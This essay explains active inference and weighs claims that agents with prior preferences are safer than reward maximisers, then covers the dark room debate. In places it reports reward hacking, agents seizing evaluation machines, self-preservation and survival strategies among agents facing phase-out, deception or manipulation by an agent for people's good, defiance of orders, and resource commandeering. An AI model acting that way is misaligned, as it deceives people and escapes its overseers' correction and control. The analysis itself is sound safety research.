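# Are active inference agents with prior preferences safer than reward maximisers?

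## Surprise, prior preferences and expected free energy

Active inference is a theory of how organisms perceive and act, and also a design for artificial agents. It comes chiefly from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who took the old idea that the brain perceives by inferring the hidden causes of its sensations and extended it to action. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and a second probability distribution, its prior preferences, which specifies how likely each kind of observation ought to be. It chooses the actions it expects to bring its observations into line with those preferences. A rough analogy is a thermostat that predicts 20 degrees and heats the room until the prediction comes true.

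Many agents that learn by trial and error instead try to collect as much of a numerical reward as they can. Some proponents of active inference hold that an agent with prior preferences is safer because it tries to match a target rather than increase a total. Critics answer that the preferences function as a reward and give the agent just as much reason to control its surroundings. Much of the disagreement is about what one equation implies, and the equation requires some definitions first.

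In this literature, "belief", "preference" and "surprise" each refer to a probability distribution or a number calculated from one. The terms can mislead because they sound psychological.

### Generative models and surprise

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over the things an agent can observe and the hidden states that produce them. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, illustrate it with a farmer who sees the crop yield but not the quality of the soil. The farmer's model contains a base probability for each soil quality, a probability of each yield given each quality, and the probabilities with which fertiliser changes next year's soil. The model is called generative because it can generate simulated harvests. The farmer can also apply Bayes' rule to the model to calculate, from an actual harvest, the probability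 that the soil is good.

For example, suppose the farmer gives good soil a probability of 0.7, and the probability of a poor harvest is 0.2 on good soil and 0.7 on bad soil. The overall probability of a poor harvest is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.35. After a poor harvest, Bayes' rule lowers the farmer's probability of good soil from 0.7 to (0.7 × 0.2) / 0.35 = 0.4.

The surprise of an observation o is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, −ln p(o). The poor harvest has a surprise of about 1.05 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). An observation the model considers certain has zero surprise, and surprise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, note that the word has caused much confusion, since the quantity measures how atypical an observation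 is, not a feeling of surprise. Their example is a fish out of water, which is in a highly surprising situation whether or not it feels anything.

With two kinds of soil the farmer can work out p(o) by hand. In a realistic model the sum runs over every possible hidden state of the world, and nobody can compute it. The way round this is a substitute that an agent can compute. Let q(s) be the agent's current belief about the hidden states s, which may be any distribution at all. The variational free energy is

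F = E[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)],

where E stands for the average under q. Because p(o, s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), the same quantity splits into

F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s|o)) − ln p(o).

The symbol D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another: the average, under the first, of the logarithm of the first divided by the second. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Variational free energy can therefore never fall below surprise, and it equals surprise exactly when the belief q is the correct Bayesian answer. If the farmer ignores the poor harvest and goes on believing in good soil with probability 0.7, F is about 1.23 nats. If the farmer moves to 0.4, F drops to 1.05, which is the surprise itself. (The name comes from a formal likeness to the free energy of thermodynamics. No physical energy is involved.)

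In this example, revising the belief closes the gap between F and surprise but leaves the harvest as improbable as before. To reduce surprise itself, the agent has to act to obtain different observations, which is why the inference is called "active". Buckley and colleagues describe an organism whose model includes a desired local temperature. Perception alone cannot make a cold organism's model correct, so the organism moves or warms itself until the temperature matches.

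### The principle and the design

At this point two different claims share one vocabulary, and the question of safety concerns only one of them.

The free energy principle is the thesis that any system that persists can be described as if it minimised the surprise of its sensory states. A living thing stays within a narrow set of conditions. Those conditions are by definition typical for it, and therefore unsurprising, so anything that continues to exist will look as if it avoids surprise. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) words the claim carefully, as one about appearance: "self-organising particles will appear to minimise expected free energy", where a particle is any thing with a boundary between itself and its surroundings. The paper treats it as a further step to write down expected free energy and use it to create systems that act on it. Active inference as a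 design begins with that step.

Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, aims to separate active inference from the free energy principle. He observes that a physicist will naturally model an organism as a random dynamical system in continuous time, while an engineer who wants an agent that plans will assume discrete states and time steps, and will need much simpler mathematics. He likens the free energy principle to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in mechanics because it is too general to specify a precise quantity for an agent to minimise. He then formulates active inference without the principle. In his formulation, perception and action both minimise a single divergence, which for action differs from one form of expected free energy by an added entropy term.

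A description that fits everything that lasts also fits bacteria and tumours, and would fit a reward maximiser that managed to last, so it cannot distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones. If active inference agents are safer, it must be because of the parts an engineer puts in: the preference distribution, the score for comparing courses of action, and the rule that turns scores into behaviour.

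### Expected free energy and its two forms

Variational free energy applies to an observation the agent already has. Planning needs a different score because it concerns future observations. In this literature, a policy is a sequence of actions the agent considers, and the agent ranks policies by their expected free energy, preferring lower values. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) classes the two free energies as fundamentally different kinds of function, despite their similar formulas, because variational free energy takes a belief as its argument and expected free energy takes a policy.

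For each policy π, the agent runs its generative model forwards to forecast the hidden states, q(s|π), and the observations, q(o|π). The model also supplies p(o|s), the probability of each observation in each state. The score also uses a preference distribution, C(o). *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) treats C as given to the agent and separate from the generative model. C is still called a "prior" because it replaces the model's own forecast of its observations in the equation, so the score treats preferred observations as if they were the expected ones.

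*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes a goal as a concentration of probability on some outcomes. A "hard" goal puts nearly all the probability on one state, while a "soft" goal spreads it over several. The designer may also supply a different distribution for each time step, which sets a sequence of intermediate goals. In general, the agent does not learn these distributions itself, so someone has to specify them in advance.

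The expected free energy of a policy, for one future time step, is

G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln q(s|o, π) − ln C(o)],

where the average now runs over the states and observations that the policy is predicted to produce. For a longer policy, the agent usually adds up the figures for the separate steps. The two standard readings of G come from grouping these three terms in different ways.

Take the first two terms together. The difference ln q(s|o, π) − ln q(s|π) measures how much an observation would change the agent's belief about the hidden state. Its average is the epistemic value of the policy, or information gain. The average of ln C(o) is the pragmatic value: how probable the predicted outcomes are, on a logarithmic scale, under the preferences. Both enter with a minus sign, so

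G(π) = − pragmatic value − epistemic value.

A policy scores well if it leads to preferred outcomes or if it leads to informative ones.

For the other form, use Bayes' rule to replace the belief the agent would hold after the observation:

q(s|o, π) = p(o|s) q(s|π) / q(o|π).

Put this into the definition and the two q(s|π) terms cancel. What remains is

G(π) = E[ln q(o|π) − ln C(o)] + E[−ln p(o|s)].

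The first average is the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones, D(q(o|π) ‖ C(o)), and goes by the name of risk. The second is ambiguity, the average uncertainty about what the agent would observe even if it knew the hidden state. Hence

G(π) = risk + ambiguity.

Van Oostrum and colleagues go from the first form to the second in this way, and *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) goes in the opposite direction.

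Epistemic value, or information gain, contributes to both risk and ambiguity, so risk does not correspond exactly to pragmatic value, or ambiguity to epistemic value. Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution and measures its spread. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) shows that information gain is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the entropy that would remain if the state were known. The second entropy is ambiguity, and the first is part of risk, with a minus sign. An agent can therefore still learn from an observation when ambiguity is zero. Risk depends on how spread out the predicted observations are as well as on how desirable they are, and it reaches zero only when the predicted distribution fully matches the preferred one, including its improbable outcomes.

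Two small simulations show how the terms affect behaviour. Van Oostrum and colleagues place an agent at the centre of a T-shaped maze, with a reward in either the left or the right arm and a cue elsewhere that reveals which. The preference distribution gives reward the highest probability, followed by nothing, then loss. At the first step the agent is most likely to go to the cue, although there is no reward there, because the cue removes its uncertainty about the arms. Once it has seen the cue, the epistemic value of every remaining policy is zero, and it goes to the correct arm because of its preferences alone. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), an agent moves around an environment with food sources. At a source, it can tell for certain whether food is there, so the ambiguity of that location is zero, and the ambiguity term is enough on its own to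 draw the agent towards food.

Some versions of expected free energy define preferences over hidden states instead of observations, and *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives formulas for both. For agents that must also learn their model, there are extra "novelty" terms, which favour policies that would teach the agent about the model's parameters. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) addresses the problem of deriving four common formulations from a single definition. Researchers still disagree about which function an agent should minimise.

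### From scores to actions

Given a score for each policy, the agent needs a rule for acting. The usual one is the softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. For each policy, take the exponential of −G(π), then divide by the sum of these exponentials over all policies:

P(π) = exp(−G(π)) / Σ exp(−G(π′)).

Policies with low expected free energy get high probability, and no policy gets a probability of zero. In van Oostrum and colleagues' scheme, the agent draws a policy at random from this distribution, carries out its first action, discards the rest and repeats the calculation at the next step. Some versions add a term for habit and another for how well each policy explains the observations so far.

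The agent multiplies G by an inverse temperature, which controls how strongly it favours the better policies. The agent chooses almost at random when the inverse temperature is near zero, and almost always chooses the best policy when it is large.

Instead of drawing a policy at random, the agent can follow the single most probable one. It can also add up, for each possible next action, the probabilities of all the policies that begin with it, and take the action with the largest total. Torresan and colleagues trained agents to cross a grid of nine squares, with 256 policies to compare, of which six reached the far corner. Several of their agents gave some failing policies at least as much probability as the successful ones, but still made the right moves most of the time because they chose the action with the largest total. An active inference agent's behaviour thus depends on its decision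 rule as well as its preferences, and a claim about how such agents behave has to specify both.

### Reward maximisers

A reward maximiser receives a number, the reward, after each step and chooses actions to maximise the expected total, often counting distant rewards for less than near ones. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains such agents, usually by letting them try actions and strengthening those that led to reward. A plain reward maximiser gathers information only when doing so should raise later reward, though designers often add a separate incentive to explore. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes active inference as including information gain in the objective from the start. Researchers disagree about whether prior preferences are fundamentally different from a reward in logarithmic form.

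### A greenhouse controller

*EcoNet* (Boik, Esterhuysen and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to heating, simulating a one-room house with two active inference agents, one for the thermostat and one for a battery. The thermostat agent could heat, cool or switch off, and its preferences centred on 18°C when the room was occupied and 16°C when it was empty. At each two-hour step it looked six steps ahead, which with three possible actions per step makes 729 policies, and took the first action of the policy with the lowest expected free energy. The designers deliberately made the heating and cooling system too weak for the job, but the room's departures from its targets still added up to only 22 degrees a day, against 64 for a house with no system. In a second run the agent had to learn how the house gains and loses heat, and by day 40 it did as well as the agent that had started with the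 correct model. The data were synthetic, and the work was funded by VERSES, a company that employs or contracts all the authors, so the result is little more than a proof of concept that a controller of this type can be built and run.

A still simpler controller is enough to test the safety argument. It controls a greenhouse whose temperature is either in range or out of range, and its prior preferences give "in range" a probability of 0.95 and "out of range" 0.05. It has two one-step policies. Running the heater leaves the greenhouse in range with probability 0.9, and idling does so with probability 0.6. The controller's sensor is perfect, so the observation and the state are the same.

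The perfect sensor removes a good deal of the machinery. It no longer matters whether the preferences apply to states or to observations. Ambiguity is zero, since anyone who knows the state knows exactly what the sensor will read. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) the expected free energy of a partly observed problem is that of a fully observed one plus ambiguity, and here only the fully observed part is left. The controller's score is its risk:

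Run the heater: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ −0.049 + 0.069 ≈ 0.021 nats.

Idle: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) ≈ −0.276 + 0.832 ≈ 0.556 nats.

Idling scores far worse, almost entirely because of its second term. Idling makes "out of range" eight times as likely as it is under the preferences. The other form of expected free energy gives the same totals, as it must.

| Policy | Chance of "in range" | Risk (nats) | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Softmax probability |
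|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the heater | 0.9 | 0.021 | −0.346 | 0.325 | 0.63 |
| Idle | 0.6 | 0.556 | −1.229 | 0.673 | 0.37 |

In each row, the risk is the negative of the sum of the two values. Idling has about twice the epistemic value of heating, even though the sensor is perfect and ambiguity is zero. The outcome of idling is harder to predict, so the reading at the end of the step carries more information. Heating still has the lower expected free energy because its advantage in pragmatic value, 0.883 nats, is larger than its disadvantage in epistemic value, 0.348 nats.

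The last column shows the effect of the decision rule. A controller that draws its policy from the plain softmax would idle more than a third of the time. With an inverse temperature of 10, it would run the heater in more than 99 steps out of 100. If it always follows the most probable policy, as the rest of the greenhouse example assumes, it runs the heater every time. A reward maximiser that earned 1 for each step in range and 0 otherwise would also run the heater, because the expected reward is 0.9 for heating and 0.6 for idling.

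## The claim that active inference agents are bounded and safer

In the greenhouse, a controller with prior preferences and a reward maximiser both run the heater. But proponents of active inference expect the two designs to behave differently once an agent is capable enough to reach its objective in ways its designers did not intend. Reward maximisers already do this, which is usually called reward hacking. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns its reward when its sensors register no mess, and so switches off its camera. The stakes are higher with today's models. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) argues that current training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat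 more cleverly. It also discusses the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers that ran their own evaluation.

### Wen's proposal

Bo Wen, a researcher at IBM, makes the most direct claim in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025). He wants to combine active inference with large language models to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of the intellectual work people can do. He calls this path "inherently safer, rather than retrofitted with safety measures". An agent that minimises surprise tries to keep its model of the world stable and predictable, which Wen regards as a "natural" aversion to risk. He contrasts this with agents that maximise reward, which may exploit a badly specified reward function and explore in unsafe ways.

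He adds that the drive to minimise surprise "promotes corrigibility", meaning readiness to accept correction from people. He does not derive this claim, and it is not obvious, because an unexpected correction is also a surprise, and an agent could avoid it either by listening to people or by keeping them away from the controls.

Engineers usually write the model of an active inference agent as tables of numbers, including one for the preferences. Wen thinks that in a complex environment these tables are no easier to read than the weights of a neural network. He proposes writing the model in English and having a language model reason with it. The English model consists of hypotheses about what the agent would observe in each state, descriptions of what each action does, preferences, and initial beliefs. His running example is an agent that solves the coloured-grid puzzles of the Abstraction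 and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test of general reasoning. One of the agent's preferences is "Maintain solution parsimony with 95% confidence while satisfying all test cases".

After each observation, the language model assesses its variational free energy in two mathematically equivalent ways, describes both results in words, and repeats this until the two accounts agree. It ranks plans in the same way, comparing them once by epistemic and pragmatic value and once by risk and ambiguity. Wen treats the agreement as a check on the reasoning, but it seems a weak one. The two forms of expected free energy are algebraically equal, but the algebra doesn't constrain a language model that ranks plans in prose. The same model also writes both accounts, so it can make the same mistake in each.

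Many such agents work together in a hierarchy, with human values at the top. Each agent passes preferences to the agents below it, along with its confidence in them, and those agents report prediction errors back up. An agent can carry out a task itself, hand it to a subordinate with a good record, or advertise for a new one. Wen expects the hierarchy to contain failures, since an error in a lower agent cannot spread without approval from above and several agents can check an important decision. The designers would also write "immutable safety constraints" into the starting prompts. But when prediction errors persist, a high-level agent creates new agents with different preferences. Wen does not explain how the constraints would stay intact through many rounds of this, and he lists drift from the original constraints as something to measure.

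He also expects instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to adopt the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources. The agents in his system may ration their computation, form coalitions, use their reputations to bargain and act to preserve themselves. He wants researchers to monitor, among other things, "the survival strategies developed by obsolete agents facing phase-out". As a safeguard, he makes such aims visible by requiring an agent to state them in English as extensions of its core preferences and by letting people audit its record of free energy. But he concedes that research on the inner workings of language models challenges the assumption that natural language makes a system more transparent.

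The most explicit safety claim is therefore that people will be able to see an active inference agent's motive for control and contain it, not that active inference removes the motive. The designer of a reward maximiser could also try to make that motive visible and contain it.

### Preferences in place of reward

Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, are more careful. Their paper is a plan for a decade of AI research, and all twenty authors list VERSES, the company behind the EcoNet house, among their affiliations. They reject the idea that an intelligent system should maximise "some arbitrary state-dependent reward". They say it should instead seek the observations characteristic of it, which its preferences define. Some preferences are strict, such as not being eaten. Others are loose, such as preferring coffee in the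 morning but still being happy with tea. They come closest to saying that active inference agents are bounded when they argue that an agent with many preferences has to satisfy all of them well enough. They call this "satisficing", which means accepting a good enough option instead of searching for the best.

The same passage raises a problem for the safety claim. Friston and colleagues describe Bayesian reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference in which the agent has a very precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and is nearly indifferent to all others. If a reward maximiser is an active inference agent with unusual preferences, the framework alone does not rule out reward maximisers, and any safety has to come from the choice of preferences.

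Friston and colleagues put most of their hopes in curiosity and shared beliefs. They expect epistemic value to make a truly intelligent agent curious about people, so that it asks them questions. Agents that share parts of a generative model can predict one another and, on this account, come to share goals. Friston and colleagues do not claim that this settles the matter. They warn against networks that fall into something like a predator–prey relationship, and they expect that dealing with bias and abuses of power will require regulation and social policy as well as engineering.

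Friston has since made similar points in public. When VERSES asked him in an interview, *Karl's Corner* (2025), what is fundamentally wrong with AI systems that fail, he spoke of inefficiency, the failure to represent uncertainty and the lack of real agency, but made no claim about safety. Prakash and Friston (2026) go further in *The Infinity of the Brain and the Void of the Machine*, writing that curious AI would require "replacing reinforcement learning with active inference" and describing the result as "aligned". Their example is a self-driving car that is curious about other road users and asks questions when it is uncertain. They also want machines to "have stakes" and bear the consequences of their own mistakes. This is an odd requirement if safety is the aim, because a machine with something to lose has a reason to protect it. The essay contains no experiments, and Friston has a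 commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of Stanhope AI.

The boldest wording is in VERSES's *R&D Overview*, an undated page on the company's website. Under "Intrinsic safety", the company promises agents that "maximize safety at all levels". Under a heading about "the homeostatic objective", it says that its agents "do not merely seek to maximize a reward function", which still allows for some reward maximisation. A homeostatic objective keeps a variable near a set point, as a body does with its temperature. The text under that heading discusses curiosity and sharing information but doesn't mention a set point. The page gives no test results for either statement.

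### Agents that infer what people want

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), by Da Costa, Gavenčiak and six others, including Friston, is the most developed proposal. They start from the fact that an active inference agent's model of the world contains its preferences. An agent that learned somebody else's model would therefore learn what that person wants, and could act on it. Learning another person's model requires structure learning, in which an agent works out which hidden things exist and how they affect one another, instead of filling in the numbers in a model that an engineer has supplied.

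Da Costa and colleagues define harm to a person as the surprise of what the person observes, under the person's own model, and well-being as the negative of that. As an illustration they take the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm. They turn it into an agent whose only preferences concern another person's harm:

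G = D(predicted harm ‖ preferred harm) + ambiguity about harm.

The preferred distribution might give the highest probability to zero harm and fall off exponentially as harm grows. The ambiguity term would lead the agent to ask people questions to find out how they are. The risk term would lead it to avoid outcomes that are improbable under its preferences, which is what Da Costa and colleagues mean by calling expected free energy cautious.

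By this definition of harm, bad treatment does less harm to people who have come to expect it, because it surprises them less. Risk is also a problem, because it is lowest when outcomes match the preferences exactly. Other things being equal, the agent does best if a little harm occurs, at the preferred rate. For example, if a better heater kept the greenhouse temperature in range with probability 0.99, the controller's risk would be about 0.025 nats, which is worse than the zero it would get at 0.95.

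Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that empathy alone does not guarantee safety, since an agent with a good model of other people can use that model to manipulate or deceive them. Even a benevolent agent might lie to somebody for their own good. Their agent would do what it judged best for people even against explicit orders, so they recommend limiting its power to intervene until it understands human interests better than people do. They also note that it might learn to protect its own existence, because it has to exist to prevent harm.

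### The argument in six premises

None of these authors sets out a complete argument that active inference agents are safer than reward maximisers. Their separate statements suggest one with six premises:

1. Prior preferences differ in kind from rewards. Wen and VERSES both rely on this contrast. Da Costa and colleagues write that active inference has no native reward function, but add that one can interpret the log probabilities as rewards.

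2. An agent inside its preferred range wants no more. The "satisficing" of Friston and colleagues depends on this, and so does the "homeostatic objective" of VERSES.

3. Such an agent therefore lacks a maximiser's reason to seek control over its surroundings. None of them says so outright, although a claim of built-in safety seems to need it.

4. The agent's curiosity does not undo this. Friston leans on it most heavily, in the 2022 plan and again in the essay with Prakash, because curiosity is what he expects to make AI considerate.

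5. The agent's aversion to uncertainty makes it cautious and open to correction. Da Costa and colleagues argue for the caution, while Wen claims both.

6. People can write down acceptable preferences, or the agent can learn them from people. Wen would write them in English, and Da Costa and colleagues would have the agent infer them.

Some of these premises could be false without making the others false. Prior preferences might be rewards in another notation, and an agent might still be content inside a range, since a designer can also put a ceiling on a reward. But a content agent may still have reason to seek control. A greenhouse controller that is satisfied with the temperature today may still benefit from locking the door so that nobody can change the temperature tomorrow. Caution could be a real advantage even if the agents are not bounded. Every version of the argument needs acceptable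 preferences, because a bounded and cautious controller with the wrong temperature range will still kill the plants.

### Kiefer's dissent

Kiefer co-authored the 2022 plan and also lists VERSES as an affiliation in his 2025 paper, so his doubts are those of an insider. He grants that an objective which keeps variables close to target values is more stable than a reward with no upper limit. He calls a "paperclip stabilizer" "perhaps less threatening" than a paperclip maximiser, the imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He also notes that such an objective could lead a system to avoid its own destruction, since being destroyed would take it outside its preferred range. But he calls this discussion a digression, because he thinks the problem with software agents lies deeper than their objectives.

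Kiefer's argument is about hardware. He holds that random physical fluctuations drive a living thing's behaviour and its body's structure channels them, so its physics and its motives are inseparable. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations to keep its code exact. Kiefer compares a program to a sign made of flaming letters, whose message depends on their shape, so any other light source would work as well as fire. He concludes that a program that calculates free energy has no motivation of its own, only a formula and fixed rules for applying it. He thinks programs without real motivation can be expected to have problems such as reward hacking, whichever formula they use.

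If Kiefer is right, the fact that living things stay within bounds does not show that software will, even if the same equations describe both. His further claim that real motives require the right kind of hardware is much more contentious. The safety argument does not depend on that claim, because an agent without motives in his sense can still do damage.

An aside in the same paper is more relevant to Wen's claim. Kiefer suggests that a powerful text predictor able to act on the world could learn to commandeer resources so that it received only inputs that were easy to predict. In a footnote he jokes, "In polite circles, this is called 'active inference'." This behaviour would be the counterpart of reward hacking in a system that minimises surprise, but Wen doesn't consider it when contrasting surprise minimisation with reward hacking.

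### What exists so far

Much of what these papers describe is still a plan. Friston and colleagues set a two-year time frame for agents that can take the perspective of their users, and an eight-year one for a shared intelligence made up of such agents and people. Da Costa and colleagues describe their alignment proposal as conceptual because it needs agents that can represent others whose models differ from their own, an ability nobody had developed when they wrote.

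The main working example that Da Costa and colleagues cite is AXIOM, a game-playing agent that VERSES presented in 2025 and that models a game as a collection of objects. They report that it masters arcade games within 10,000 steps of play and uses data, computation and parameters more efficiently than deep reinforcement learning. Atari 100k, a standard benchmark for fast learners, allows 100,000 steps. Friston is an author of both their paper and the AXIOM paper. Da Costa and colleagues cite these efficiency results to show that structure learning is practical. Arcade games usually reward a player for getting more points, so mastering them is little evidence that an agent would stop once it had enough.

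Other work is closer to physical equipment. VERSES (2025) reports a robotics architecture that works without pre-training, and the company has reorganised its teams around financial services, smart cities and robotics. The EcoNet simulation again tested performance, measuring how close a controller kept a house to its target temperatures.

Wen does at least suggest how safety might be tested, by adding three measures to ARC: how an agent responds to human feedback mid-task, how far its preferences drift under pressure to perform, and how closely its reasoning resembles a person's. He also invites other researchers to compare his design with reinforcement learning agents on shared safety measures, which is the comparison needed to test the claim. He reports no results of his own and calls his predictions hypothetical.

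## The dark room problem

Wen expects active inference agents to be cautious because they try to minimise surprise. The best-known objection is that an agent with no other aim should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Psychologists and philosophers have raised this objection against theories that the brain minimises surprise, since people and animals don't behave this way. An AI system that stayed in such a room might seem safe, but it would be useless. Replies to the objection explain how a surprise minimiser could do something useful, but they also imply different ways it could go wrong.

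### The objection

*The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) defines the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it only minimised its prediction errors, the mismatches between its sensations and predictions. Under simplifying assumptions, a weighted sum of these errors can stand in for surprise.

The objection assumes that the agent can choose its surroundings and learns its model from what it observes. Suppose that on a busy street one of four equally likely events happens each minute. Even with a perfect model of these odds, the agent's surprise is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, every minute. In a dark, silent room the same thing happens every minute, so the probability the model assigns to it climbs towards 1 and surprise falls towards zero. An agent whose only goal is low average surprise should therefore choose the room and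 stay there.

In a note to *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), the philosopher Colin Klein traces the idea to David Mumford, who wrote in 1992 that the cortex strives for perfect prediction and compared that state to nirvana. Mumford meant this as an observation, but Klein treats it as a serious problem for any theory that tries to explain motivation by prediction alone. He thinks the proposed solutions either fail to fit the evidence or require an impossible amount of computation. He thinks the free energy principle might escape the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real organisms.

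### A model that does not expect dark rooms

The standard reply is in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), written as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark).

Thornton points out that surprise depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. In his example, players running around the edge of the pitch would be surprising at a football match but not at an athletics meeting. He argues that if agents can have any model, the claim that they minimise surprise is true by definition. If they have only the frequencies of their raw sensations to go by, the claim is no longer true by definition, but it implies that they should move to the least stimulating place they can find and never leave.

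Friston answers that agents do have substantial models. An agent minimises H(s|m), its average surprise under its own model m. A dark room has low entropy H(s), but that measures only how much the sensations vary. Evolution has given most animals models that predict a rich and changing environment, so they find a dark room surprising and leave. Animals that live in caves have models that suit caves. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) calls the problem "merely a misapprehension" on these grounds. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has nevertheless repeated the objection in a recent book, and the book review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives him the same answer.

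The mathematics of this reply is sound. If a model gives darkness a probability of 0.01, each dark moment has a surprise of about 4.6 nats, far more than the street would. But the surprise only stays high if the model doesn't learn, because an agent that keeps count of what it sees will soon come to expect darkness. The expectation of light has to withstand a great deal of contrary evidence to get the agent out of the room, and an expectation like that is hard to tell apart from a preference.

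Thornton also shows how much a surprise-minimising agent's behaviour depends on its model. He imagines four robot cameras in a football stadium that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. Each sees a pink blob in the corner of its picture. The first judges the blob by the three-dimensional objects it expects in a stadium, so it moves to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. The second judges by the statistics of the picture itself, finds blobs normal and does nothing. The third expects texture, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands football roughly as people do, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

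Friston replies that evolution, or a designer, would select the camera with the lowest average free energy. Clark objects that somebody must first decide what job the cameras are for and how long to test them. Friston says the job is to keep free energy low over time, "nothing more, and nothing less". That answer may work for organisms, if those that keep free energy low are the ones that survive, but it doesn't work for cameras, because the standard for a useful machine comes from what its designer wants. The camera that does nothing has very low surprise, but a designer who wanted good film of the match would reject it if the film was poor.

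### Hunger and the Homeostatic Room

The debate resumed in 2020 in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone direct the objection at predictive processing, a group of theories in which the mind's main aim is to minimise prediction error. They begin with the reply most people think of, that anyone in the room would soon get hungry and leave to eat.

Critics answer that hunger is easy to predict. They quote Klein, who imagines lying in the dark and predicting that "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". The prediction is accurate, so it produces little prediction error. A hungry person would of course leave, but the critics want an explanation of why minimising prediction error would make them do so.

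In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that organisms make "optimistic predictions". The body keeps expecting adequate blood sugar even during a famine, so hunger keeps producing prediction error until the organism finds food. This explains why people leave the room to eat, but the explanation relies on a built-in expectation that works like a set point.

In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone equip the dark room with a thermostat, a drip that supplies the right balance of electrolytes, and whatever else the body needs, and call the result the "Homeostatic Room". This room meets every bodily expectation, so a surprise minimiser should be content to stay, but they doubt that a person would. To explain why people would leave, a proponent of surprise minimisation has to add further expectations, about seeing friends or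 going on hikes.

### Predictions that act as desires

Sun and Firestone accept that people would leave the dark room if they predicted that they do not linger in such places, but they worry that a prediction of this kind could explain any behaviour after the fact. They compare it to the way the behaviourist B.F. Skinner defended his theory that reinforcement explains behaviour. The linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves and play music in private, though nobody rewards them for it. Skinner said that they reinforce themselves, and Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it explained nothing.

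Sun and Firestone think self-prediction faces the same choice. On this account, people dance because they predict they will not stay still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds. If somebody stayed in the dark room for a year, we could explain that just as well by saying they predicted they would stay.

They also point out that there are two ways to remove a prediction error. A thirsty woman who predicts that she will drink can find water or, perhaps more easily, stop predicting that she will. Perhaps no evidence can change her prediction. But people forgo water when they learn that it is unsafe or when they are fasting, so they seem to revise such predictions. A theorist could add an exception for each case, but with enough exceptions the prediction would merely describe what people do.

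Van de Cruys and colleagues answer by appealing to precision, the confidence that an agent attaches to a prediction. An agent acts to fulfil its confident predictions and revises less confident ones in light of evidence. Some bodily predictions are precise from birth, and others become precise through habit or by learning from parents and peers. A hunger striker temporarily holds political expectations with more confidence than bodily ones. A child who thinks of herself as a maths whiz, but finds that she is not very good at maths, revises her expectation, which becomes less like a goal and more like an ordinary belief. They conclude that there is "no essential difference" between goals and beliefs. They consider the theory highly testable because anyone who specifies an organism's body, environment and initial expectations can derive what the theory predicts it will do next.

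For an artificial agent, this flexibility could be a problem. A greenhouse controller that can lose confidence in its target might conclude from a long cold spell that warmth is unrealistic, and stop heating. But if it can never lose confidence, it will keep pursuing the target even when circumstances have made the target a bad one, like a thirsty person who drinks unsafe water.

Sun and Firestone are not persuaded by the appeal to optimism, because whether a prediction is optimistic depends on what a person wants. An ascetic might look forward to a day of solitary meditation, and someone else to a feast with friends. Proponents of predictive processing want to replace beliefs and desires with predictions alone, but they can't say which predictions are optimistic without knowing people's desires. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, similarly criticises a toolkit with "no desires, no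 drives, no reward signals". Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) describe the dark room as the main thought experiment behind the view that a theory of the mind needs desires at some point.

Pessimistic predictions are even harder to explain. Sun and Firestone describe someone who expects to drink too much on a night out and so takes less cash. If predictions caused their own fulfilment, expecting to drink too much would make this person drink more, and friends who had heard the prediction would help it come true.

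Engineered active inference agents avoid this difficulty because they keep their forecasts separate from the preference distribution C. The greenhouse controller forecasts that idling will keep the temperature in range with probability 0.6, but C assigns that outcome 0.95, so the controller runs the heater. Forecasting frost does not lead it to cause frost. Anyone who adopts this solution largely concedes Sun and Firestone's point, since C functions as a desire even if the literature calls it a prior.

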